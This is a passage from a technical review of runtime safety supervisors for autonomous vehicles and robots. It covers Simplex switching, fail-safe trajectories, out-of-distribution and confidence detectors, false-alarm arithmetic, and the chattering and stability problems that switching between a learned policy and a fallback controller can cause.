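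Suppose the supervisor has just accepted the plan "hold speed, brake, brake, brake, stay stopped". The car holds its speed for one step, and the braking commands remain stored. The learned policy then proposes to accelerate. The fallback adds braking commands after the acceleration, but the car still hits the vehicle ahead in simulation. The supervisor therefore rejects the new plan, and the car begins the stored braking. The learned policy can take control again as soon as one of its proposals passes the check.

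The safety theorem guarantees that the system stays safe, whatever the learned policy and the fallback produce, if the first stored sequence is permanently safe and the supervisor accepts only permanently safe candidates. The proof is again by induction. If the stored sequence is permanently safe at one step, any accepted replacement is too. After the vehicle executes the first command, the remainder is permanently safe from the new state, so the next step also starts with a permanently safe stored sequence.

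A supervisor that rejected every candidate would satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one, about transparency. It shows that the vehicle executes the learned policy's own command at every step if every such command is recoverable, the fallback finds a permanently safe continuation whenever one exists, and the supervisor accepts every permanently safe candidate. Real systems will seldom meet the last two conditions exactly, because a cautious check also rejects some safe sequences, but a clumsy fallback then reduces performance and not safety.

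Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated robots that start around a circle and have to reach the opposite side. They deliberately made both controllers unsafe by cutting their calculations short. With seven robots, the fallback once proposed paths that crossed, and the robots stayed safe by following the stored sequence. With twelve, the supervisor rejected ten proposals, but all the robots arrived and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7. For seven robots with sensor errors or disturbances, computing the reachable states took 1.5 to 2 milliseconds on a laptop.

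The second test used simulated F-16s that flew toward the center of a circle from all sides. The main controller simply aimed for the far side. The fallback was a set of neural networks that compress a large collision-avoidance table originally designed for encounters between two aircraft. The supervisor required a separation of 1,500 feet.

| Aircraft | Closest approach with the original system | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
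|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The original system was also safe with four aircraft, but it forced much larger detours. With fifteen, the aircraft flew in something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

The laptop simulated one aircraft 55 times faster than real time. If a single processor simulated all fifteen, it could cover only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, and these aircraft start almost a minute away from the center. The bigger obstacle to using the method on roads is that one supervisor checked the commands of every robot and every aircraft, so it could predict what all of them would do, while a car's supervisor controls only one of the vehicles in the scene.

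### Fail-safe trajectories on a full-sized car

The method in Pek's doctoral thesis, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (TU Munich, 2020), also stores an escape plan, called a fail-safe trajectory, but checks it against every movement that other road users could legally make. The trajectory must end in a backup set, for example with the car standing still in a safe place or following another car at a safe distance.

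In each planning cycle, the software first predicts the area that each road user could occupy at each future moment. It starts with every physically possible movement, allowing for measurement errors, and removes those that traffic law forbids. Next, it identifies the states that are safe indefinitely because the car has enough room to brake behind the vehicle ahead or swerve into the next lane. It then computes which parts of the road the car can reach without entering an area that another road user could occupy, chooses a corridor through them and optimizes the braking and steering.

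The fail-safe trajectory branches off from the planner's intended trajectory at the last moment when a safe way out still exists. If the software finds a fail-safe trajectory in time, the car may follow the intended trajectory up to the branching point. Otherwise, the car follows the previous fail-safe trajectory, which is still safe because the earlier prediction included everything that other road users could legally do in the meantime.

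Pek ran 127 tests with a BMW 7-series on a closed track at up to 15 m/s. The obstacles were foam cars and foam pedestrians, and software added any moving vehicles to the car's model of its surroundings. One planner was designed to be malicious and chose random speeds and oscillating paths. In one run, it accelerated the BMW to about 10 m/s towards a foam car without reacting to it, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped the BMW just in front of the foam car. In another, at 13 m/s, the BMW swerved into the next lane. When a simulated car cut in and braked hard, the BMW braked too. In a second version, the other car started closer and the shoulder was available, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder.

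In simulation, Pek also combined the method with a lane-changing policy learned by trial and error. On its own, the policy crashed in nine of ten runs, after 30 seconds to seven minutes, but it never crashed with the safety layer.

To find out how often the method would intervene in ordinary traffic, Pek recorded four drives by a human on a 17 km route in and around Munich and checked the driver's actions afterwards. Predicting the other road users took 20.1 milliseconds on average and planning the fail-safe trajectory took another 16.1, well within the 200 milliseconds between sensor updates. In the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed, or 1.6 percent. Of these failures, 47 were justified, mostly because the driver was following too closely or the sensor data were very uncertain. The other 54 were unnecessary: 33 occurred because the software did not yet account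 for right-of-way rules, 14 because the optimizer failed for unknown reasons, and seven when a car turned into a parking area outside the map.

The intervention rate of 1.6 percent amounts to 101 failures in a 21-minute drive, or almost five a minute. The failures came in clusters, so a passenger would have noticed fewer interruptions than that. The longest needless interruption would have slowed the car from 13.6 to 8.9 m/s in 1.75 seconds.

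Pek also asked 31 people in a driving simulator to compare an ordinary adaptive cruise control with one that had the safety layer. They felt significantly safer with the layer in four of five scenarios. But only the version with the layer received information about cars cutting in, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference came from the fail-safe trajectories.

### Reachable sets in 25 milliseconds

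For their small racing cars, Musau and colleagues make the simpler assumption that each opponent keeps its current speed and direction for the next second. The supervisor represents the reachable sets of its own car and the opponents as chains of boxes, and also switches to the fallback if its car's chain overlaps an opponent's. They chose one second because the cars drive at no more than 1.5 m/s and can stop in that time.

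The calculation is limited to 25 milliseconds. It starts with ten time steps, which produce boxes larger than the area the car could really reach, so they can cause false alarms. If there is time left, the software halves the length of each step and repeats the check with tighter boxes. It stops when it estimates that another round would take too long, and it uses only results from completed rounds.

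Musau and colleagues tested three main controllers in simulation: a neural network that steers from camera images, a path follower that keeps to the middle of the track, and a gap follower that heads for the largest open space. Each drove 60 one-minute runs without switching and 60 with it.

| Main controller | Runs with collisions, no switching | Runs with collisions, with switching |
|---|---|---|
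| Neural network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Switching helped the neural network a lot but made the gap follower worse. All ten of the gap follower's collisions happened at the lowest speed and with the smaller number of cars, a setting in which it had not crashed on its own. The fallback, which Musau and colleagues did not verify, was a cautious version of the same gap follower with a top speed of 0.3 m/s. The opponents were driving at 0.5 m/s, so they may have run into a car that had suddenly slowed down. In later experiments, looking more than one second ahead eliminated the remaining collisions, but the fallback then drove much more of the time.

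On the racing car's computer, the check took about 10 milliseconds on average and exceeded its time limit in at most 0.03 percent of cases. In the simulations, which ran on a laptop, it exceeded the limit in almost 3 percent of cases. Both computers used ordinary Linux, which cannot guarantee that a program finishes on time.

### How pessimistic should the prediction be?

The constant-velocity assumption is easy to compute and causes few needless stops, but it fails when another driver brakes or swerves. If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 10 m apart, the assumption predicts that the gap will never change, so a supervisor using it detects no danger. But if the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car follows half a second later at 4 m/s², they collide after 1.8 seconds with a speed difference of about 9 m/s. Predicting the most likely movement, for example with a trained network, handles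 everyday braking and merging better, but it can miss a sudden manoeuvre, which is by definition not the most likely movement.

Worst-case predictions account for sudden manoeuvres, but the range of positions they cover grows rapidly with time. If another car's acceleration could be up to 3 m/s² higher or lower than expected, its possible positions span 3 m after one second, 27 m after three and 75 m after five, and they soon block the whole road. A fallback that brakes gently makes this worse, because the car takes longer to stop and the supervisor has to predict further ahead. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses fail-safe braking of 4 m/s² as a compromise between comfort and excessive caution.

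Uncertainty about the car itself has a similar effect. Musau and colleagues allowed for increasingly large errors in their model of the racing car. The neural network drove 80 percent of the time with no allowance for error, and 45 percent of the time with an allowance of 30 percent. When the car also had to estimate its position from its sensors, the network drove less than 2 percent of the time with an allowance of 45 percent.

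Several systems use both most-likely and worst-case predictions. *SanDRA* (2025), a design for cars in which a large language model makes the driving decisions, uses the most likely movements to account for interaction with other drivers and worst-case sets to ensure safety. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), every component that plans a manoeuvre must also supply a fail-safe trajectory, which the supervisor checks against the worst case. The car can then start to merge, expecting the driver behind to make room, as long as it can still return to its own lane if the driver doesn't. Pek demonstrated this on a lane change recorded in dense traffic. The car never had to use its fail-safe trajectory, although at first there could have been a collision if the driver behind had accelerated.

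Even these worst cases assume that other people obey the law. Pek's model normally rules out a pedestrian stepping into the road in front of a car, because this is illegal. In one of the Munich recordings, a man looking at his phone does this, and the guarantee would not have covered him with the rule in place. Pek removed the rule for him before running the scene, and suggests that a separate prediction module could make that decision. The fail-safe trajectories then began to slow the car about 1.8 seconds before the planners that relied on the most likely movement reacted. RSS's guarantee is limited in the same way, because its proof no longer applies once the lead car brakes harder than b_max. None of these predictions can include a road user that the sensors have missed, although Pek's software adds imaginary vehicles at the edge of the sensors' range.

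### Safe commands that make the journey fail

The supervisor in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) accepts a command only if the car stays safe and can still finish its journey. To check this, it predicts the car's next few steps of movement and its progress through the journey: which checkpoints it still has to visit, which zones it must avoid, and how much of its fuel budget is left. A supervisor that checks only for collisions will accept a command that takes the car past the last turn it could take to finish the journey.

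They tested this in a highway simulator by inserting faults into the route commands, such as skipping a checkpoint or entering a forbidden zone. Each method drove 108 runs. Without a supervisor, the car completed 44 percent of its journeys. A Simplex supervisor that checked only driving safety did no better, because it never detected a route fault. With the additional check, the car completed 73 percent. A supervisor that checked the route rules only in the present state detected many of the faults, but the car still completed only 44 percent of its journeys because it was often too late to recover.

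In a smaller trial of 36 runs per method, a learned policy chose the commands. The policy completed 28 percent of journeys on its own, 25 percent with the ordinary Simplex supervisor and 75 percent with the journey check.

The journey check also needs to look far enough ahead. The car completed 52 percent of journeys when the check looked one step ahead and 72 percent when it looked four steps ahead. Looking more than four steps ahead made almost no difference. In runs without faults, the supervisor wrongly rejected 1 to 11 percent of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it looked.

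The supervisor intervened in all 30 runs that still failed, and 24 of them involved a failure of ordinary driving safety. Most took place in dense traffic. The fallback could only slow down and follow its lane while trying to keep the journey possible, which was often not enough to get the car back on course. Tsai and Hariri propose pairing the supervisor with a stronger fallback and software that can plan a new route.

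## Can the supervisor judge how far to trust the learned policy?

The checks described so far predict where each command would take the car. The supervisor can also estimate whether the learned policy is likely to be right, which matters most when the physical model predicts no danger. In heavy rain, for example, a camera network may place a car 60 m ahead when it is only 30 m away. A supervisor that relies on the same estimate will calculate that there is ample room to brake until it is too late. A component that detected that the camera images were unlike the training data could have given a warning earlier.

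### Unfamiliar inputs

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built such a detector. One version uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. It usually reconstructs images like those in the training data well and others poorly, so the reconstruction error measures how unfamiliar an image is. Another version uses a network that maps familiar images close to one central point, and measures a new image's distance from that point.

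Nobody knows in advance how large an error should raise the alarm. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore set aside some familiar images for calibration and turn each new error into a p-value, the fraction of calibration images with an error at least as large. If 5 of 1,000 calibration images have such an error, the p-value is 0.005. The supervisor could raise the alarm whenever the p-value falls below a threshold ε. In this method, called conformal anomaly detection, ε is the upper limit on the false-alarm rate for images from the same source as the calibration images, so engineers can set that limit directly. The method doesn't limit how many unfamiliar images the detector misses.

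Even ε = 0.01 would allow 360 false alarms an hour at ten images a second. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore combine many p-values, p₁ to p_N, into one number:

M = ∫₀¹ (k·p₁^(k−1)) · (k·p₂^(k−1)) · … · (k·p_N^(k−1)) dk

M grows only if many of the p-values are small. With k fixed at 0.5 instead of averaged over all values, each p-value multiplies M by 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5 and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. If M starts at 1 and the images are familiar, so that the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, its expected value stays at 1 and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 percent. Starting from 1, M reaches 125 after three p-values of 0.01 in a row, but it passes 100 only after eleven p-values of 0.1, or just over a second of images.

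M also shrinks during familiar driving. After ten seconds, it would typically be down to a few billionths, and reaching 100 would then take about 15 p-values of 0.01 instead of three. A detector that runs continuously therefore has to discard old evidence. The version with the central point uses a sliding window of recent images. The autoencoder version generates several variants of the current image and combines their p-values. *Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) uses ten variants per image and an alarm threshold of 100.

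Cai and Koutsoukos tested the detector in CARLA on an emergency braking system whose distance estimates could be very inaccurate in simulated rain. It raised very few false alarms and responded in less than a second. It also detected lines that an attacker had painted on the road to mislead a self-driving network. But a car at 15 m/s travels 15 m in a second, more than half of the 27 m takeover distance in the earlier example. An alarm also doesn't prove that the policy is about to fail, since the image may be rare but harmless.

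### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose the supervisor checks ten times a second and each check has a 0.01 percent chance of raising a false alarm. An hour contains 36,000 checks, so if the errors are independent, the fallback takes over needlessly 3.6 times an hour. Reducing this to one needless takeover in 1,000 hours would require a false alarm rate of one in 36 million checks.

False alarms at successive checks are correlated, because camera images taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical. If a reflection on a wet road triggers a false alarm in one image, it will probably do so in the next. If each false alarm has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another at the next check, false alarms come in runs of ten on average. Passengers then experience one interruption of about a second every 2.8 hours, instead of 3.6 brief ones every hour. The similarity between images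 also violates an assumption behind the p-values, that the images could equally well have arrived in any order, so the calibrated false-alarm rate is not guaranteed for any particular drive.

A common remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row before taking over. If the errors were independent, requiring three would reduce needless takeovers to one in about 28 million hours. But if false alarms come in runs like those above, 81 percent of the runs would last long enough to pass the filter, leaving a needless takeover every 3.4 hours. The filter also delays justified takeovers by 0.2 seconds, which adds about 4 m to the takeover distance in the worked example. To cut needless takeovers to a tenth, the supervisor would have to wait 2.2 seconds, during which the car travels 33 m.

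Filtering therefore works well against random sensor noise but poorly when the detector consistently misjudges a scene. Missed alarms are also correlated. A detector that overlooks a problem in one image will probably overlook it in the next, so ten checks a second do not provide ten independent chances to catch it.

### Confident and wrong

Many learned planners generate several candidate trajectories and assign each a probability. These probabilities are a poor guide to safety when used as a measure of confidence. *REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured this for four learned planners on nuPlan, with other vehicles reacting to the car. A threshold on the planner's own confidence, set to catch 95 percent of at-fault collisions, also flagged on average 83 percent of the cases without such a collision. Random flagging that caught the same share of collisions would have flagged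 95 percent of those cases.

Wang and colleagues did better with a network that uses the planned trajectory to predict whether the car will collide or leave the road. nuPlan's recordings contain few such failures, so the team created artificial labels. They covered the car's outline with circles and calculated a penalty that rises steeply as an obstacle enters a circle. They labeled a trajectory dangerous if its average penalty exceeded a threshold. The supervisor combines the network's prediction with the planner's confidence. At the setting that catches 95 percent of collisions, this reduced false alarms from 83 to 58 percent of safe cases.

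They added a detector for unfamiliar scenes, which estimates how probable a scene is given the training data. They treated the more common half of nuPlan's 73 scenario types as familiar and the rarer half as unfamiliar. The detector still accepted 61 percent of unfamiliar scenes when its threshold was set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones. It was the best of the eight methods they compared. Neither of their detectors comes close to an error rate of 0.01 percent.

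The two detectors catch different problems. In one familiar scene, a left turn through dense traffic, the chosen trajectory and the planner's alternatives all led to a collision. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would not have flagged this. In another scene, a turn across traffic, the scenario type was missing from the training data, and the planner had high confidence in a hazardous plan. Wang and colleagues therefore count a decision as safe only if the scene is familiar and the decision is certain. Together, the detectors found 91 percent of potentially unsafe cases, compared with 55 and 66 percent for two existing methods that each used only one kind of check. But their definition of "potentially unsafe" includes every unfamiliar scene, even if the car drove through it without a violation, so the result partly measures how well the system recognizes rare scenario types.

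### Comparing the learned policy with the rules

A supervisor only has to decide whether the learned policy is likely to do better than the rule-based controller in the current situation. Zhong Cao and colleagues developed this idea in a series of papers. *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reversed the usual roles. The rule-based controller normally drove, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) took over only if the rules seemed to be handling the situation poorly and confidence in the policy was high.

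They measured confidence with the Lindeberg-Lévy central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the average of n independent results scatters around the true average with a standard deviation of about σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single result. Suppose the rules earn an average reward of 0.7 in some situation, the learned policy's recorded average is 0.8, and σ is 0.4. With only four records, the uncertainty in the policy's average is 0.2, and the chance that the policy is really better is about 69 percent. With 100 records, the uncertainty falls to 0.04 and the chance rises above 99 percent. The approximation is least accurate when there are few records, which is when the supervisor most needs a reliable answer. In a simulated two-lane roundabout, combining the rules and the learned policy outperformed using either alone.

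*Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) replaced the formula with an ensemble of ten networks. Each network started from different random values and learned from a different random selection of the driving data. The networks' estimates converged where data were plentiful. The variance between them was 0.005 in a situation that occurred 431 times in training, compared with 0.017 in one that never occurred.

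Each network estimates the value of taking an action now and following the rule-based planner afterwards. This value is roughly the probability of completing the maneuver, because the reward is 1 for success and 0 for a collision or getting stuck. The estimate resembles the recoverability check, but it uses statistics from past driving instead of a physical model.

The supervisor accepts the learned action if its average estimate is at least as high as the rule-based action's, the share of networks that favor it exceeds a threshold, and the training covered both actions often enough in similar situations. Zhou and colleagues set the thresholds for network share and training coverage by hand. To count similar situations, they divided the range of each state variable into ten bands. Three vehicles with four variables each give a trillion combinations of bands, so this method suits short lists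 of positions and speeds much better than camera images.

The tests used a left turn at a T-junction without traffic lights, simulated in CARLA. The learned policy alone performed worse than the rules until it had trained for about 120,000 steps. The combined system outperformed the rules at every stage, and its success rate over 1,000 attempts rose from 67.2 to 94.8 percent. In one attempt, the networks' outputs suddenly diverged when a car turned left in front. The supervisor switched to the rule-based planner, which braked almost to a standstill, and returned control to the learned policy less than half a second later.

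Stricter thresholds did not always help. Once the policy was well trained, requiring more than 40 percent of the networks to favor it reduced the success rate, because the rule-based planner, which was worse at this turn, then drove more often. At a threshold of 100 percent, the planner drove all the time. Raising the coverage threshold improved results up to a point, but raising it above about 80 could make them worse. The best settings therefore depended on how well both the policy and the planner handled this particular turn. Even at its best, the system failed about one attempt in 19, so it can outperform the rules without being safe.

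In *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested a later version of the method on an experimental vehicle and demonstrated it at the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing. They report that it matched or outperformed the car's existing driving policy at every stage of learning. This result supports the idea that a car can keep learning without getting worse on average, but a demonstration can't show how often the confidence estimate fails in rare situations.

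*Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) applies a similar idea to training. One policy learns from human guidance and another learns by itself, and the system compares their expected returns, taking into account its confidence in them. Using only average returns led to a 50 percent decline during training, while including confidence limited the decline to 20 percent.

A network can also estimate collision risk directly. Luo and colleagues trained one on simulated drives. They let the fallback take over when it had the better balance of expected speed and collision risk, and they tuned the weights on speed and risk by hand.

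Disagreement between planners is useful only if they make different mistakes. Zhou and colleagues' networks share one design, and each learns from about 80 percent of the data, so they can all make the same error. Two separate planners may also agree on a bad plan, as in the intersection scene from *Mosaic*. A supervisor that checked only for disagreement would have let the car drive on in that scene. When two planners do disagree, the supervisor still has to determine which one is wrong.

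### Switching by score and by scene

*SAH-Drive* (Fan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) also uses a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, most of the time and a learned planner for unusual scenes. The learned planner is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into possible trajectories. The system simulates and scores both planners' trajectories the same way PDM-Closed scores its own proposals. A switching mechanism called a decision neuron then chooses between the planners on two timescales.

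On the short timescale, two thresholds divide the scores into poor, ordinary and excellent. If only one planner's score is poor, the other planner drives. If both are poor, the learned planner drives, because it may find a way through. A scenario-based rule uses runs of scores, and returns control to PDM-Closed after that planner has several excellent scores in a row. Several low scores in a row for the learned planner indicate that the car is trapped, for example behind a vehicle it can't pass, and the learned planner keeps searching for a way out. The rule thus infers the type of scene from the planners' scores, without having to recognize a construction site, for example.

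If both planners have at least ordinary scores, their longer record decides. Each planner has a weight w, which changes according to the difference between its score s and the threshold for excellent, s₁:

Δw = A⁺ · exp(−1 / (τ⁺(s − s₁))) if s > s₁

Δw = −A⁻ · exp(−1 / (τ⁻(s₁ − s))) if s < s₁

The constants A and τ set the size of the changes. With both equal to 1, a score 0.5 above the threshold adds 0.135 to the weight, but a score 0.2 above it adds only 0.007. Scores close to the threshold therefore hardly change the weight, which works as a running tally of clear successes and failures. Fan and colleagues modeled the formula on how connections between nerve cells strengthen or weaken.

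They then tested the system with only one planner or only one part of the switching mechanism. The table shows the results on interPlan's 80 difficult scenes, with separate scores for three types of scene.

| What remains | All scenes | Accident sites | Overtaking | Jaywalkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 64 | 44 | 78 | 47 |
| Learned planner only | 62 | 44 | 74 | 44 |
| Rule-based planner only | 40 | 0 | 9 | 29 |
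| Both planners, score rule only | 58 | 26 | 67 | 46 |
| Both planners, scenario rule only | 43 | 5 | 24 | 29 |
| Both planners, long-term record only | 62 | 53 | 68 | 47 |

The learned planner accounts for most of the gain. Adding PDM-Closed and the full switching mechanism raised the score from 62 to 64, equivalent to fewer than two more perfect drives over 80 scenes. The long-term record alone did as well as the learned planner alone, and better than the full system at accident sites.

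Switching made more difference on another set of hard scenes, nuPlan's Test14-Hard with reacting traffic, where SAH-Drive scored 83 and PDM-Closed 75. On an ordinary test set, however, PDM-Closed alone scored slightly higher, 92 to 90. Fan and colleagues also combined PDM-Closed with a different learned planner, PlanTF. On interPlan, the pair scored 40, while PlanTF alone scored 33 and PDM-Closed alone scored 42, so switching between two planners can perform worse than using the better one alone.

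SAH-Drive's learned planner drove 6.7 percent of the time in an ordinary intersection scene and 43.3 percent in an overtaking scene. The switching therefore responds to the type of scene, but its purpose differs from a Simplex supervisor's. When both plans are poor, SAH-Drive chooses the planner more likely to make progress, whereas a Simplex supervisor would choose a verified emergency maneuver. Choosing progress helps on interPlan, where a stuck car scores zero. SAH-Drive also takes up to a second for some decisions, which is too slow for a safety check that has to finish within a tenth of a second.

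### Combining confidence with physical checks

A physical check can guarantee safety if its model is right, but it can't detect that the model's inputs are wrong. Confidence measures can react to rain, painted lines or missing training data, which the physical model may not include. But their thresholds come from calibration data and tests, and the policy can be confident and wrong. Zheng and colleagues regard such thresholds as empirical evidence that cannot replace formally established safety conditions.

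The physical check must therefore be able to trigger a takeover by itself. If the supervisor required both alarms, a confident policy could drive the car out of the recoverable region. Letting either alarm trigger a takeover preserves the guarantee but causes more needless takeovers. Two independent alarms that are each wrong in 0.01 percent of checks cause 7.2 needless takeovers an hour, compared with 3.6 for one alarm.

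A graded response can reduce this drawback. In Zheng and colleagues' scheme, the supervisor first tightens the conditions under which the learned policy may act as uncertainty grows. It may then block individual actions, and it hands over to the fallback only if the evidence no longer supports relying on the policy. In a moderately unfamiliar scene, the car might therefore increase its following distance instead of braking in an emergency manoeuvre.

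The supervisor can also use confidence to adjust the physical check. *Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors* describes a monitor that uses a trained predictor to estimate the areas other road users could enter. The monitor calibrates these areas on data so that they contain the true paths with high probability, then checks whether the car's plan enters them. If the predictor has recently performed badly, the monitor enlarges the areas. This lets the car avoid some of the excessive caution of worst-case predictions in ordinary traffic and become more careful when the predictor starts to fail. The check is still probabilistic, and the monitor can correct for errors only after the predictor has begun to make them.

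## How can switching itself cause danger?

Even if each switch triggered by the supervisor's checks is correct by itself, a series of switches can make the car jerk or oscillate.

### Chattering at the takeover boundary

Engineers call rapid alternation between two controllers chattering. Suppose a car follows another at the same speed and at exactly the takeover distance. The learned policy accelerates at 1 m/s², so the gap soon becomes too short, and the fallback takes over and brakes at 6 m/s². If the system uses the same threshold to hand control back, the learned policy resumes as soon as the gap is long enough and accelerates again. Six steps of acceleration cancel one step of braking, so the car holds its speed on average by braking in one step out of seven. At ten decisions a second, it brakes for a tenth of a second about 1.4 times a second, and every switch changes the commanded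 acceleration by 7 m/s².

Chattering doesn't invalidate the safety proof, because every state along the way is still recoverable. But passengers feel each jolt, and the driver behind sees the brake lights flicker. Real brakes also build up force too slowly to follow pulses of a tenth of a second, so the car's motion departs from the model used in the proof. Jäger and colleagues describe a similar effect in safety filters, where small fluctuations near the boundary turn a constraint on and off. They say the results include jerky commands, worse performance and worn actuators.

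A faster supervisor makes the jolts smaller but more frequent. At 100 decisions a second, the car's speed varies by 0.06 m/s instead of 0.6 m/s, but control switches about 29 times a second instead of three. If the supervisor could react instantly, it would switch infinitely fast and the car would slide along the boundary. *Stability analysis and controller synthesis for hybrid dynamical systems* (Heemels, De Schutter and colleagues, 2010) explains that this sliding motion occurs when the controllers on both sides of a boundary push the system towards it. An infinite number of switches in a finite time is called Zeno behavior. No computer can switch that often, but when a mathematical model does, a proof that considers only the motion between switches may fail.

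While the car slides along the boundary, it follows a control law that nobody designed. Suppose it is driving at about 20 m/s, 1 m/s faster than the car ahead. With a response time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², the required gap shrinks by about 4 m for every 1 m/s that the car slows down. The actual gap is closing by 1 m every second, so the car stays on the boundary by slowing at an average of about 0.25 m/s², a rate that neither controller commands. This braking is gentle, but it keeps the car at the edge of the recoverable region, with no margin for errors in the model.

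Sensor noise can also cause chattering. If the true gap is exactly at the threshold, and each reading is independent and equally likely to be too long or too short, a system that checks ten times a second will reverse its decision five times a second on average. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026), a paper on industrial process control, notes that noisy measurements can lead to chattering and, with some settings, chaotic behavior.

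Other road users may have the same effect. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) analyzes a system that switches between a performance mode and a safety mode. A disturbance that alternately pushes the system towards the boundary and away from it can make the system chatter as fast as the disturbance changes. On a road, this could be a driver ahead who keeps speeding up and slowing down. A disturbance that always pushes in the most dangerous direction doesn't cause chatter, at least in exact arithmetic, so a test against only that worst case would miss the problem.

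### Two stable controllers can be unstable together

Chattering keeps the car near a boundary, but switching can also drive it further and further off course, even if either controller alone would bring it back. The standard example comes from Branicky and is used in a survey by Heemels and colleagues. The version below is ten times slower.

Let x₁ be a robot's distance to one side of its path and x₂ its heading relative to the path. The robot has two controllers:

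A₁: x₁' = −0.1x₁ + x₂, x₂' = −10x₁ − 0.1x₂

A₂: x₁' = −0.1x₁ + 10x₂, x₂' = −x₁ − 0.1x₂

For small angles, A₁ can represent a controller that drives slowly and steers sharply, and A₂ one that drives ten times as fast and steers gently. The −0.1 terms add some damping. Under either controller, the robot weaves across the path about once every two seconds, and each weave is about 18 percent smaller than the last.

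Now suppose A₁ acts when the robot is heading back to the path (x₁x₂ < 0) and A₂ acts when it is heading away (x₁x₂ > 0). The robot starts 0.1 m from the path and parallel to it. It approaches slowly while steering sharply, so it crosses the path at a steep angle of about 0.3 radians. It then moves away fast while steering gently, and is 0.9 m from the path before it turns back. Each quarter turn of this cycle multiplies the state by 3.01, only slightly less than the factor of √10 (about 3.16) without damping. A full cycle would multiply the state by about 80, although the small-angle model would fail before then.

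If the supervisor applies the same controllers the other way round, the robot approaches fast with gentle steering and moves away slowly with sharp steering. The state then shrinks to about a third in each quarter turn, much faster than under either controller alone. Each quarter turn lasts half a second, so a supervisor that applied this rule half a second late would produce the unstable switching pattern instead. The example exaggerates the effect, because no real vehicle changes its speed tenfold in an instant.

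Jäger and colleagues use a stabilizing rule that lets their robot switch from its slower fallback to its faster one only while it is heading back to the path. Removing this rule made little difference in simulation. The average recovery time fell from 2.46 to 2.41 seconds, and the largest deviation rose from 0.967 to 0.977 m.

Tests of a few switching patterns cannot rule out instability. In the example above, every fixed mixture of the two controllers is stable, but the alternation between them is not. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) makes the stronger point in its title that even a system that is stable under every regular pattern may be unstable under an irregular one. According to Heemels and colleagues, the system is stable however the supervisor switches if a single energy-like function shrinks under both controllers. But engineers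 seldom have such a function for a learned policy, whose behavior they cannot write down in a formula.

### How much time between switches is enough?

Another way to ensure stability is to switch rarely, so that the disturbance from one switch dies down before the next. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that the time between switches only has to be long enough on average. They require the number of switches N in any interval of length T to satisfy

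N ≤ N₀ + T/τ.

Here τ is the average dwell time, and the chatter bound N₀ allows occasional bursts of fast switching. With τ = 12 s and N₀ = 3, for example, the supervisor may switch up to eight times in a minute.

The theorem also requires an energy-like function V for each controller. While a controller is in charge, its V must shrink at a rate of at least 2λ₀, and no controller's V may be more than μ times as large as another's in the same state. Under these conditions, the system is stable for any N₀ if τ is long enough. The required length follows from counting gains and losses. In time T, the energy shrinks by a factor of e^(−2λ₀T), but each switch can multiply it by μ because a different function then applies. The losses exceed the gains in the long run if

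τ > ln(μ)/(2λ₀).

For the robot above, suitable functions are V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂² and V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂². Each shrinks at a rate of 0.2 under its own controller, and either can be up to ten times the other, so μ = 10. The theorem therefore requires an average of more than ln(10)/0.2 = 11.5 seconds between switches. This requirement is only slightly cautious here, if at all, because a supervisor that switched every 11.4 seconds, always at the worst moment, would make the state grow by almost 1 percent per switch.

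Stability in this sense doesn't ensure safety. Each switch in a burst can multiply the state by about three, so a burst of three could increase a deviation from 0.1 m to about 3 m, and the theorem guarantees only that the deviation would shrink later. Engineers also can't assume that a time between switches that guarantees stability as a minimum will do so as an average. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives a counterexample.

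A safety takeover can't wait 11.5 seconds, because a car at 15 m/s would travel more than 170 m in that time, and the takeover distance in the worked example was 27 m. Hespanha and Morse warn against forcing every controller to stay in charge for a fixed time, because in a nonlinear system the state can grow without limit before the time is up. The usual solution is to let the supervisor switch to the fallback at any moment and delay only the return to the learned policy. The fallback drives during the delay, and it can keep a vehicle in the recoverable region safe for as long as necessary.

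But delaying only the return to the learned policy makes the wait longer. If the learned policy misbehaves as soon as it regains control, the system switches twice almost at once. The fallback must then drive for 23 seconds at a time to keep the average time between switches above 11.5 seconds.

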